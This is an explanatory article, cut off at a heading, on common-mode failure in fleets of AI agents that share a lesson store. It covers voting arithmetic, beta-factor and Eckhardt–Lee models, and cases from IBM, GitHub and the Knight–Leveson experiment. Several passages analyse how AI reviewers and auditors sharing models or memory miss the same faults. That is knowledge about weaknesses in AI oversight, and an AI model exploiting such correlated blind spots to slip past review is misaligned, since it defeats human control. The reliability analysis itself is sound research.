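# Common-mode failure and design diversity in AI agents that share what they learn

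## Redundant agents, shared lessons and the failures they have in common

Common-mode failure is the failure of several redundant parts together from one shared cause. It matters wherever engineers rely on spares, because a spare protects a system only if it still works when the first part has failed. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines the closely related "common cause failure" as the failure of several items from a single cause when one would otherwise treat the items as independent, and notes that this possibility makes redundancy less effective. The entry *common mode failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the commission's online dictionary, adds that the parts fail in the same manner. In practice the two terms mean much the same thing, and nuclear regulators mostly write "common-cause failure".

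The same problem arises with AI agents, which are language models joined to software that gives them tools, instructions and memory to carry out tasks. One operator may run a fleet of hundreds of agents that all draw on a single store of lessons from past work. Every agent then benefits from a good lesson, but a wrong one can make them all fail at once. Reliability engineers have long used design diversity to address this problem, building redundant parts in different ways so that they do not contain the same faults. A second remedy is to divide the store into partitions, so that each lesson reaches only some of the agents.

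### Three agents and a vote

Redundancy means having more parts than the job needs. In computing, a classic arrangement uses three units that do the same work and a voter that passes on whatever at least two of them output. Lyons and Vanderkulk, who analysed it in 1962, traced the idea to John von Neumann.

Suppose that three agents each get 1 task in 100 wrong, and that one agent's error makes another's no more or less likely, a condition called failure independence. The vote goes wrong only if at least two agents err on the same task. For any given pair, the chance that both err while the third is right is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99. There are three such pairs, and all three agents err together with a chance of 0.01³, so the vote fails with probability

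3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 3 tasks in 10,000, against 100 in 10,000 for a single agent.

Hardware has achieved gains of this size. According to NASA, the triplicated logic in the Saturn V rocket's onboard computer was about twenty times more reliable over a 250-hour mission than a single set would have been, and used about three and a half times as many components. On longer missions the advantage reverses. Lyons and Vanderkulk warned that triplication is of little use, and can even do harm, if the single unit is unreliable. With only two possible outputs, it does harm when the unit's error rate is above one half. The voter can fail too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), an analysis of three language-model agents under a majority vote, assumes a voter that fails once in 1,000 demands, which is three times the failure rate in the calculation above.

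Now give all three agents the same wrong lesson. Say that it applies to 1 task in 100 and that any agent following it fails. On those tasks the agents produce three matching wrong outputs and the vote passes them on. On the other 99 the agents err as before. The vote now fails with probability

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000298 = 0.0103,

or 103 tasks in 10,000 instead of 3. A single agent with the same lesson fails on 199 in 10,000, so voting removes a little under half of the errors where it used to remove 97 percent. Extra agents barely help. Five independent agents under a majority vote would err about once in 100,000 tasks, but five agents that have all read this lesson still err at least once in 100.

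A shared failure is also harder to notice. The Saturn computer had circuits that flagged disagreement between its triplicated parts, and an operator of agents can likewise halt a task when two agents differ. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) notes that a shutdown system with this kind of pair is unsafe only if both channels are faulty. By the same reasoning, two agents that each err independently on 1 task in 100 both fail on only 1 task in 10,000, and their disagreement alerts the operator to the other errors. Agents misled by the same lesson do not disagree, so the operator gets no alert.

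### From a finished task to a stored lesson

IBM includes a lesson store in CUGA, its multi-agent assistant, and in its business platform watsonx Orchestrate. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the store works and what went wrong with it.

The cycle begins when an agent does a task and software records the trajectory. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as the sequence of thoughts, actions and results from the initial request to the final outcome. A language model then reads the trajectory and writes one to three short lessons about what to do differently. Many lessons repeat one another, since agents may run into the same quirk of a program in five different tasks. A second step therefore groups similar lessons and merges those that give the same advice, keeping a count, called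 support, of how many lessons went into each guideline. In one of IBM's tests, 147 trajectories yielded 290 lessons, which were merged into 191 guidelines, 144 of which had a support of one. When an agent starts a new task, it receives either all the guidelines or a selection. The selection always includes guidelines with a support of three or more, and adds others whose original task resembles the new one.

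Sharing lessons can improve agents' performance. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3 percent of a set of simulated office and household tasks with its full set of guidelines, up from 79.8 percent without them. In a working assistant, one agent tried to file an expense claim before converting the photographed receipt to an accepted format, and had to submit the claim twice. Another agent, working for a different employee with a different type of image file, later retrieved the lesson and converted the receipt first.

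A wrong lesson spreads the same way. One guideline with high support was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. This works if the agent knows the limit, but the agent assumed it was 20 when the program's default was 5. It therefore stopped after the first page, which had five items, and missed the rest. It failed a task that it had passed without any lessons. The IBM team reworded the guideline by hand so that agents would set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty, and the agent then passed the task.

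Jayaram and colleagues conclude that support measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct. Under selective delivery, only the guidelines with the most support go to every agent, so a common mistake spreads most widely. The same model also did the tasks, wrote the lessons and merged them. Five lessons that agree may therefore be five copies of one misconception, and counting them as five independent pieces of evidence overstates the support for it.

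Other stores vary the steps. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026), agents retrieve parts of other agents' successful trajectories instead of lessons drawn from them. *XferAgent* (2026) keeps one record of experience for each agent and another that all agents contribute to. In Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview for periodically cleaning up a store, a model reads the existing store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store in which the latest value replaces contradicted entries. The latest value can be wrong, but the old store is kept, so a person can compare the two. Engineers have also begun to treat fleet memory as a separate problem, with rules on which agents may read what.

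### What the agents in a fleet share

Agents may share more than the lesson store. Each component below is a possible common cause of failure, and several of the examples come from IBM's own account.

| Shared component | How one fault in it reaches many agents |
|---|---|
| Model | Every copy has the same gaps and habits, such as assuming a page limit of 20. |
| Harness (the software around the model) | IBM's test harness swallowed an error message; every task failed after one call to the model, and the log looked plausible. |
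| Instructions | A mistaken or ambiguous line gives every agent the same false premise. |
| Tools and data sources | A stale cache or corrupted document supplies the same false fact to every agent that queries it. |
| Lesson store | Every agent that retrieves a wrong lesson may act on it. |
| Model that writes the lessons | Its omissions and errors pass to all readers. IBM's first merging prompt produced only twelve tidy rules, which raised DeepSeek's score by 2.9 points where the full set raised it by 9.5. |

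Faults in two components can also combine. The paging guideline did harm only in combination with the model's guess about the limit, and an agent whose model looked up the default first could have followed the guideline safely. This is a reason to mix models even when they all read one store, although mixing does not help when a lesson is wrong for every model.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, measure shared causes of failure in a group of reviewing agents by finding the smallest number of root faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and three rely on the same stale feed of system measurements, the number is one. It is also one if the three use different models but read the same corrupted feed, and adding reviewers cannot raise it while the rule still requires three approvals. The number depends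 on which dependencies the analyst lists, so two reviewers that query different services look independent if the analyst misses that both services read the same database. It measures exposure to faults, not the probability of a wrong approval, since a reviewer that sees a false reading may still reject the action.

Products already let an agent share a memory with the agent that checks its work. GitHub (2026) built one memory for its code-writing and code-reviewing agents, so that each can use what the other has learned about a project. It switched the memory on by default for individual subscribers in March (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). The company reports that developers merged 90 percent of the coding agent's proposed changes with the memory and 83 percent without it. However, if an entry in the memory is wrong, the coding agent may follow it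 and the reviewing agent may approve the result because it relies on the same entry.

As a safeguard, GitHub attaches to each memory the lines of code that support it and has the agent check those lines before relying on the memory. When GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines, the agents consistently caught them. A memory that cites real lines but draws too broad a rule from them would be harder to catch.

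### Building the parts differently

Copies protect only against faults that affect them separately. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why this is a particular problem for software. A physical component can wear out in one unit while its neighbour keeps working, but software does not wear out. It fails because of design faults introduced when someone wrote or changed the program. A program that has failed in some circumstances will fail again whenever they recur, until someone removes the fault, so three copies facing the same circumstances will fail together.

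Language-model agents are less repeatable than ordinary programs. Jayaram and colleagues found that roughly 32 of 168 tasks switched between passing and failing across runs of DeepSeek with identical settings. Some of an agent's errors therefore resemble random hardware faults, and a vote among copies can remove some of them. A wrong lesson behaves more like a design fault. It stays in the store until someone corrects it, and it does damage each time an agent retrieves and follows it.

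In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming as a defence against design faults. Separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions run together, and a voter compares their outputs. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that having the teams work separately would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults.

Bishop distinguishes two assumptions behind the method. The weaker is that separate teams will make different mistakes, so coincident failures, in which two or more versions fail on the same input, become rarer. The stronger is that failures are independent, so the chance that versions A and B both fail is the chance that A fails multiplied by the chance that B fails. The calculation for three agents used the stronger assumption. Experiments have since shown that separately written programs fail together too often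 for it to hold. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, also found substantial common-mode failure when AI agents wrote the versions. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) concludes that an operator of voting agents has to measure their diversity, because models with different names are not necessarily diverse.

Even in principle, the versions in N-version programming share one component, the specification. A shared lesson store plays a similar role in a fleet of agents. If an operator buys models from three developers but has them all use the same store, a mistaken lesson can still reach all three.

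### Masking an error and limiting its reach

Diversity among agents can mask errors or limit how many agents fail at once, and people often credit it with both. It can mask an error when several agents work on the same task and check one another, because a vote or a reviewer can stop one agent's bad output if the others get it right. Most agents in a fleet, though, work on separate tasks. When only one support agent answers a customer, there is no correct output from another agent to replace a wrong one, so diversity can only limit how many agents fail at once.

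Suppose 1,000 agents each work on a separate task of the same kind, and any store of shared lessons has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a lesson that makes every agent reading it fail. If all the agents share one store, the expected number of failures is 10, but either all 1,000 fail or none do. If they are split into ten partitions of 100, each with its own store and the same independent chance of a bad lesson, the expected number is still 10, but a single wrong lesson stops only 100 agents. The chance that at least one group fails rises from 1 percent to about 9.6 percent, while the chance that all 1,000 fail together becomes negligible. Partitioning therefore replaces a rare disaster with smaller, more frequent failures, which is worthwhile if 1,000 simultaneous failures do more than ten times the harm of 100, but not if only the total number of failures matters.

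The calculation also assumes that the partitions fail independently. If one model writes the lessons for all ten, it may write the same wrong lesson ten times. Partitions also keep good lessons from spreading, along with bad ones. Kim and colleagues filled a shared repository with trajectories from more than 30 different agents and found that both weaker and stronger agents benefited, and that the gains continued as the repository grew.

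How much safer a fleet becomes with deliberately different agents or a divided lesson store is therefore a matter of degree. When agents check one another, it depends on how many errors different agents catch that similar agents would share, especially when they have all read the same wrong lesson. When agents work separately, it depends on how much using different models or partitioning the store shrinks the largest joint failure, and how much useful learning the fleet loses as a result.

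## Probability models of versions that fail together

The calculation for three agents and a vote dealt with one known cause, a wrong lesson covering 1 task in 100. Reliability engineers can seldom list every cause of failure that redundant parts share, let alone estimate the probability of each. They therefore use models that describe the overlap between failures as a whole. The simplest model adds a single number to the calculation for independent failures. Later models explain where the overlap comes from and show when different versions could in principle fail together less often than independent ones would.

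### A fixed share of common failures

The beta-factor model splits a component's failures in two. A fraction β comes from causes that strike every redundant part at once, and the rest strike each part independently. Take three agents that each fail on 1 task in 100, with β = 0.1. Shared causes then account for a failure chance of 0.001, and each agent has about 0.009 left over. A two-out-of-three vote fails if a shared cause strikes, or if at least two agents fail separately:

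0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012.

The vote's failure probability was 0.0003 when agents failed independently. About four-fifths of the vote's failures now come from the tenth of agent failures that are shared, and adding agents does not reduce them. A vote of five agents under the same assumptions still fails about 0.0010 of the time.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the model to AI systems that review one another's work. They list the components that the systems share, such as the model family, the tools and the hosting, and give each component some chance of making every system miss the same fault. Let γ be the chance that at least one component does so, and let q be the chance that a system misses the fault for reasons of its own. Then k systems all miss it with probability

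γ + (1 − γ) × q^k.

As k grows, the second term approaches zero and γ remains. Suppose every system misses 10 percent of faults. A system with one completely unrelated reviewer then lets 1 percent through. If γ is above 0.01, no number of related reviewers can match that.

The value of β for AI systems is much less certain. In IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, the expected values for diverse electronics are roughly 0.005 to 0.05. Ghanem and Al-Bander obtain 0.46 for language models, starting from an earlier finding that nine model judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent votes. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For nine judges to be equivalent to two, ρ must be about 0.44. At a 10 percent error rate, this gives a γ of 0.046 in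 the beta-factor model, and so a β of 0.46.

The tenfold gap between the two figures is at most suggestive, because the judges were grading generated text rather than auditing a system, and 0.046 is the largest γ that fits the correlation. The same correlation could arise even if there were no fault that every judge is certain to miss, and in that case adding judges would continue to catch more faults.

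A single β can also obscure which agents share a cause of failure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* applies the model to three agents that read hazard statements from web pages about chemicals, and defines shared failures as a fraction of the best agent's failures. Assuming a perfect voter, raising that fraction from 0 to 1 increased the upper estimate of the vote's failure probability only from 0.061 to 0.071. The best agent had not failed in 90 runs, so it had few failures to share. The main risk to the vote was the two weaker agents failing together, and the formula treats any failures they share beyond the best agent's as coincidence. If a wrong lesson misled only those two, the vote would fail, but the shared term would not include that failure.

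The same experiment shows why overlap is hard to estimate from repeated runs. If the two weaker agents had failed independently, both would have failed in about three runs, but there were no such runs. This is only weak evidence that the agents tend to fail on different substances, because the failures involved so few of them. Of the seven substances with several hazard statements, one agent failed on one and the other failed on three, so there was a 4/7 probability of no overlap by chance. Seventy runs on seven substances therefore provide little more information about overlap than seven runs would.

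The beta-factor model also assumes that parts with nothing in common fail independently. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that this need not hold for reviewers, since even unrelated reviewers can miss the same hard cases.

### Inputs that are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, expressed this last point mathematically. They imagined a large population of programmers, any of whom could write a version from the same specification. θ(x) is the proportion of the population whose version would fail on input x. They called it the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it the difficulty function. The model assumes that a developer picks versions from the population independently and at random, and that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution.

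The derivation takes three steps. On one given input x, two randomly picked versions both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the developer picked them separately. Averaging over all inputs gives E[θ²], where E stands for the average. One version alone fails with probability E[θ], so independence would require the joint figure to be E[θ]². The difference between the average of a square and the square of an average is the variance, which gives

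P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that occurs in use. Separately written versions therefore fail independently only if all these inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered this unlikely in most applications.

For example, let θ be 0.5 on 1 percent of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. A single version fails with probability

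0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599.

Two versions fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025.

If the two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The true figure is some 70 times higher. This can happen even if the two programmers never talked, copied each other or used the same tools. If the first version fails, there is an 83 percent chance that the input was a hard one, and the second version fails on hard inputs half the time. The second version's chance of failing therefore rises from 0.6 percent to about 42 percent.

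How far versions depart from independence depends on how unevenly their failures are spread across inputs, not on how many failures there are. Versions that have the same 10 percent chance of failing on every input fail independently, but versions that fail very rarely can be strongly dependent if their few failures all fall on the same inputs. A fleet whose agents rarely make errors may therefore still have nearly all its errors in common.

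In the example, a majority vote improves only slightly on a single version. Each version fails on half of the hard inputs, so a vote among three also fails on half of them, as does a vote among 3,000. The three-version vote fails with probability 0.0050, against 0.0060 for a single version and about 0.0001 for three independent ones. Where θ is above one half, extra versions make the vote worse, because the majority is usually wrong. Eckhardt and Lee showed that for some distributions of θ, the system improves up to a certain number of versions, seven in one of their examples, and then gets worse as more are added. They also proved that if θ never exceeds one half, a majority vote is on average no worse than a single version.

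With milder variation, voting remains worthwhile. In the case Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable to expect in practice, no version failed on nearly 99 percent of inputs, and no input caused more than a tenth of the population to fail. A single version failed 2 times in 10,000. Voting among five versions reduced this rate about a hundredfold, but the reduction would have been more than a hundred thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, rather than the five that independence would require.

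θ can vary because some parts of a problem are harder to get right than others. Bishop describes another reason, which requires no common mistake. Suppose that a program raises an alarm if any one of many conditions is true. An error in one condition then changes the output only when all the others are false, because otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. Suppose also that the others are all false on a fraction P₀ of inputs, and that two versions have unrelated internal errors, in different conditions, with probabilities a and b. The versions fail visibly with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀, so if their failures were independent, they would fail together with probability abP₀². But both errors become visible on the same inputs, so the joint probability is close to abP₀, which is higher by a factor of 1/P₀. If the other conditions are all false on 1 input in 100, the versions fail together about 100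 times as often as independence predicts.

Agents often produce outputs that can mask errors. If a reviewing agent rejects a change for any of a dozen reasons, an error about one reason will not show in its verdict when another applies. The failures of two such reviewers could be strongly dependent even if their models and lessons had nothing in common.

### What an average can support

Every quantity in the Eckhardt–Lee model is an average over versions that someone might have written, so a particular pair can do better or worse. If two versions fail on sets of inputs that don't overlap, they never fail together, even if the population they came from has a large variance. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program, which rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, some single versions were likewise more reliable than some votes among three.

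A developer usually cannot calculate the variance either. Estimating θ(x) for even one input requires many separately written versions, and a project with that many versions would have little need for the estimate. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* treats the model as essentially conceptual for this reason. The model is a reason to distrust any claim that two versions with failure rates of 1 in 1,000 make a system with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, but it does not give the system's actual failure rate.

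Littlewood and colleagues add that an average can understate the value of diversity. In their hypothetical case, adding a second version only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but it lets the developer be 99 percent confident that the failure probability is no higher than 0.001, instead of 0.01. This could happen if good versions all contained the same few faults while bad versions had additional faults scattered over different inputs. A second version would then help little if the first was good, but a great deal if it was bad. An operator who wants protection against an unusually poor agent may therefore have reason to pay for diversity even if it hardly changes the average.

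### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee let diversity arise by chance, with every version drawn from the same population. A developer can instead force it by having one team use one programming language and test method and the other team use different ones. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each development method, A or B, now has its own difficulty function, and the chance that one version from each fails on the same input is

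P(both fail) = E[θ_A × θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if inputs that are hard under method A tend to be hard under method B, and negative if they tend to be easy under method B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, versions built with forced diversity could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

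The table continues the earlier example by pairing method A with different partners. Method A has a difficulty of 0.5 on a particular 1 percent of inputs and 0.001 on all others.

| Pair | Chance that both fail | Figure under independence |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions from method A | 0.0025 | 0.000036 |
| One from A and one from B, whose hard 1 percent is a different 1 percent | 0.000011 | 0.000036 |
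| The same, with a further 0.1 percent of inputs that are hard for both | 0.00026 | 0.000042 |
| One from A and one that fails at random on half of all inputs | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |

When no input is hard for both methods, the mixed pair fails together less than a third as often as independence predicts and less than 1/200 as often as two versions from method A. When just 1 input in 1,000 is hard for both, the mixed pair fails together six times as often as independence predicts, though still far less often than two versions from method A.

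The versions in the last pair in the table fail independently, but the pair is still worse than two versions from method A because the version paired with A's is so unreliable. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the best pair may be two versions from the best method if the alternative is poor enough. When the developer does not know which method is better, however, mixing is a sound default. The square of θ_A − θ_B cannot be negative, so the joint failure probability of a mixed pair is never greater than the average for the two unmixed pairs. Littlewood and Miller proved a similar result for larger numbers of versions, in systems that work as long as any one version works. Other things being equal, five versions from three methods are more reliable split two, two and one than three, one and one.

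The same rule does not hold for majority voting. Consider three small sets of inputs, each making up 0.5 percent of the total. Versions from method A always fail on the first and second sets, those from method B on the second and third, and those from method C on the first and third. Every version therefore fails on 1 percent of inputs. A vote among three versions from method A also fails on 1 percent, because they all fail on the same inputs. With one version from each method, two of the three fail on each set, so the vote fails on 1.5 percent. Forced diversity has raised the vote's failure rate by half, even though all three versions no longer fail on the same input. Littlewood and colleagues note that such cases exist. This arrangement would help an operator whose system halts when any agent disagrees, but not one who lets the majority decide, since the vote would fail more often.

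#### Arranging and verifying a negative covariance

To get a negative covariance, a developer needs methods that are weak on different inputs, with no large class of inputs that both handle badly. Bishop reports a measured case from tests on versions of a nuclear protection program. Some pairs of faults biased a yes-or-no output in opposite directions. The fault in one version could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so at most one version could be wrong on any given input. Two agents would be a similar pair if one erred only by approving too much and the other only by rejecting too much. They would never make the same mistake, but the operator would need another way to settle their disagreements.

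Such a mechanism is easier to recognise afterwards than to design. Littlewood and colleagues observe that developers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of their methods, and that when they do, they know which mistakes people are likely to make, not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. A rare mistake can cause more failures than a common one if it affects inputs that occur more often. The parts of development also interact, so a manager who knows that two programming languages have different weaknesses, and that two test methods do too, still does not know how different the four combinations of language and test method are.

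Confirming a low failure probability also takes many tests. To be 99 percent confident that the probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a target ten times lower takes ten times as many. For the mixed pair with separate hard inputs, showing that joint failures are rarer than independence predicts would take about 128,000 tests without a joint failure. The pair would average 1.4 joint failures in that many tests, so it would probably not pass, even though the claim is true.

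Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental programs. It was positive for the Knight–Leveson versions and negative for an experiment in which researchers had planted errors. The negative case needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. Littlewood and colleagues considered it rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

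AI-written software makes it practical to estimate θ_A and θ_B directly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) replaces separate teams with different combinations of model, programming language and prompt, any one of which can be changed while the others stay fixed. Each combination is a method in Littlewood and Miller's sense. Versions are now cheap enough that an experimenter can generate dozens from each method and run them on a set of test inputs, which no industrial project with human programmers could afford. The estimates are still only as good as the test inputs and the means of deciding which outputs are correct. The hardest inputs to obtain are likely to be the rare ones on which both methods fail.

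### A shared lesson as a source of difficulty

The difficulty function can describe a lesson store, although this is an inference from the models and not something Eckhardt and Lee or Littlewood and Miller proposed. Let θ(x) be the chance that an agent fails on task x given what it has read. A wrong lesson raises θ for every reader on the tasks it covers and leaves it unchanged on the others, which increases both the average and the variance of θ across tasks.

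Before the three agents read the same wrong lesson, θ, the probability that an agent fails a given task, was 0.01 for every task. Its variance was therefore zero, and two agents failed together on 1 task in 10,000. Afterwards, θ is 1 on the 1 percent of tasks the lesson covers and 0.01 on the rest. A single agent's failure rate roughly doubles, but the joint rate for two agents rises a hundredfold, to 101 in 10,000. Multiplying their individual failure rates would give only 4 in 10,000. An operator who monitored individual error rates and assumed independence would notice a moderate decline in reliability but miss most of the damage to the system's redundancy.

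Littlewood and Miller's formula shows how much a different model could help when both agents read the same store. If the second agent's model is immune to the lesson, as a model that looked up the page limit would have been to IBM's paging guideline, its difficulty stays at 0.01 on every task. The covariance is then zero, and the two agents fail together on only 2 tasks in 10,000. If the lesson misleads both models, they again fail together on 101 tasks in 10,000. The benefit of using different models with a shared store therefore depends on how often a wrong lesson harms one model but not the other.

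Correct lessons have the opposite effect, which can be just as large. In the earlier example, θ was 0.5 on 1 percent of inputs and 0.001 elsewhere. If a correct lesson reduces the 0.5 to 0.05, a single agent fails a quarter as often, but two agents fail together about 96 times less often, because the lesson reduces difficulty on the inputs where both were most likely to fail. Sharing lessons makes agents more alike, but its effect on joint failure depends on whether the lessons mostly make the hardest inputs easier or make other inputs hard.

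So far both agents faced the same task, as they do when they vote or check each other. Littlewood and Miller showed that inputs and programs play interchangeable roles in the model, so it can also describe agents working on separate tasks. Let φ be the proportion of all inputs on which a given version fails. If the same randomly picked version handles two separate inputs, it fails on both with probability E[φ²] = E[φ]² + Var(φ). Var(φ) now measures how much versions differ in quality, and the first failure is evidence of a bad version rather than a hard input.

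In a fleet, a "version" is everything the agents share, including the model and the lesson store. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents on separate tasks, the store had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a lesson that made every reader fail. Any two agents then fail together with probability 0.01, rather than the 0.0001 expected if they failed independently, even though their tasks are unrelated. To reduce this term, an operator has to make the store's quality less variable, for instance by checking lessons before release, or give agents different stores. Reducing the variance over stores may not change the variance over tasks, and vice versa.

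### Limits on what one dataset can provide

All these models take the versions as given and estimate how often they fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a learner can deliberately produce predictors that do not fail together. "Monoculture" here means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or data, so if one bank wrongly rejects a person, every bank does. The learner must use a single set of correctly labeled random examples to produce k predictors that are each accurate overall and unlikely to all be wrong about the same case.

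If each of k predictors had its own independent dataset, joint errors would be easy to reduce, because if a single predictor gets a case x wrong with probability q, all k would get it wrong with probability q^k. Cohen and colleagues prove that when the predictors share one dataset, some learning problems require more data to reduce the chance of a joint error on some case to γ (here a target, not the shared failure chance above). The dataset must be larger than the usual one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). Adding predictors does not remove this requirement, up to a limit set by the permitted error rate. The limit is just under 50 predictors when each may err on 1 percent of cases.

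In the proof, one positive case is hidden among many negative ones. If the dataset omits the positive case, all its labels are negative, and nothing distinguishes the hidden case from the other unseen ones. An accurate predictor can label only a few cases positive without making too many errors. Even together, the k predictors therefore label fewer than half of the unseen cases positive, and more than half the time they all miss the hidden case.

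In practice, the hidden case is a rare group of people or tasks. If the group makes up a fraction p of the population, a dataset of m examples omits it with probability (1 − p)^m. When m = 1/p, the dataset contains about one member of the group on average, and the chance of omission is 37 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 4.6 times as many examples, and reducing it to 0.1 percent takes about 6.9 times as many. These increases are modest, but an operator can reduce the chance only by adding data. Similarly, several models that draw lessons for a lesson store from the same trajectories cannot supply a lesson about a kind of task that no agent has yet met.

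Other errors come from the learner's own random choices, such as the starting values of a network, and there one dataset can be enough. If most random seeds lead to the right prediction on x, training k times with fresh seeds gives k real chances. Cohen and colleagues prove this for learners that are replicable at each point. For such a learner, if one fixes the seed and trains on two fresh datasets, the predictions on x agree with probability at least 1 − ρ. Then, for any x with q below one half, the chance that all k predictors are wrong is at most

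(2q + √ρ)^k

for a fraction of at least 1 − √ρ of datasets. With q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, three predictors all err with probability at most 0.008 on at least 90 percent of datasets. It may seem odd that stability should produce diversity. The reason is that a learner which hardly reacts to the choice of dataset must owe most of its remaining errors to the seed, and a new seed is free.

The data needed for replicability grow roughly as 1/ρ², so Cohen and colleagues find it more efficient to collect a separate sample for each predictor, unless the operator wants replicability for other reasons. They also use an earlier theorem to show that splitting a fixed amount of data can help. If one of the rules the learner considers is perfect, the joint error of two predictors trained on separate halves shrinks faster, by a logarithmic factor, than the worst-case error of one predictor trained on all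 the data. Each of the two may be less accurate than the single predictor, so splitting helps only if it is enough for one of them to be right.

The guarantee no longer holds if there is no perfect rule. The joint error of two predictors trained on separate halves is E[q²], the same expression as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. It can lie anywhere between E[q]², the value if the predictors fail independently, and E[q], the value if the second predictor adds nothing. Training on separate data removes the errors that come from an unlucky sample, but not those that occur because every predictor is the wrong kind of rule for the same cases.

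The results concern yes-or-no predictions with a fixed correct answer, and Cohen and colleagues leave generative tasks to future work. One of their inequalities nevertheless carries over readily to agents. They consider k models that developers fine-tune separately from the same pretrained model, the backbone. If q_B is the error probability on a case given backbone B, the probability that all k models err is E[q_B^k] with a shared backbone and E[q_B]^k with separately trained backbones, and the second is never larger. Applying this to a lesson store instead of a backbone is again an inference. If a store has a 10 percent chance of containing a lesson that makes failure certain on some task, and agents otherwise fail on it 1 percent of the time, two agents both fail with probability 0.10 when they share a store and 0.012 when their stores are independent. As with the ten partitions, the 0.012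 figure assumes that one model has not written the same wrong lesson into both stores. The more likely such duplication is, the closer the joint failure rate gets to 0.10.

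## Experiments with programs written independently by people

Eckhardt and Lee's model implies that whenever some inputs are harder than others, separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Experiments are needed to measure how much more often. Early trials of N-version programming could not do this, because the researchers either assumed that failures were independent or had not designed the trial to test it. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the first large experiment designed for that test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

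### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the other 18. They all worked from the Launch Interceptor specification, which describes part of a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It outputs that decision and its intermediate results, 241 yes-or-no values in all. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to address ambiguities that another team found in an earlier experiment. Ron and colleagues gave the specification to coding agents in 2026, according to Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026).

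The students were told not to discuss the work with one another and got answers to their questions only by email. They all wrote in Pascal but could choose their own way of working. Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program got a different set of inputs, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

Knight and Leveson then ran each version on the same million random inputs and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong. Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. The worst failed on just under 1 percent. The average failure rate was 7 in 10,000.

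The test of independence starts from these individual rates. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If the versions fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that exactly one version fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀ × pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all the versions. The chance that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁, or about 127 inputs in a million at the measured failure rates. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight versions failed. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they divided it by the standard deviation the count would have if the versions failed independently. The result was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

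The tenfold excess understates the damage to a voting system, because an input on which eight versions fail is counted only once. The published counts imply that an average pair of versions failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicts. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that a two-out-of-three vote, averaged over all possible groups of three, failed 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about 640 times less often.

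Some groups of versions would have gained almost nothing from voting. Version 25 failed on 97 inputs, and versions 3 and 8 each failed on 94 of those. A vote among these three would have been wrong at least 94 times, so it could hardly have improved on version 25 alone.

### Why the versions failed together

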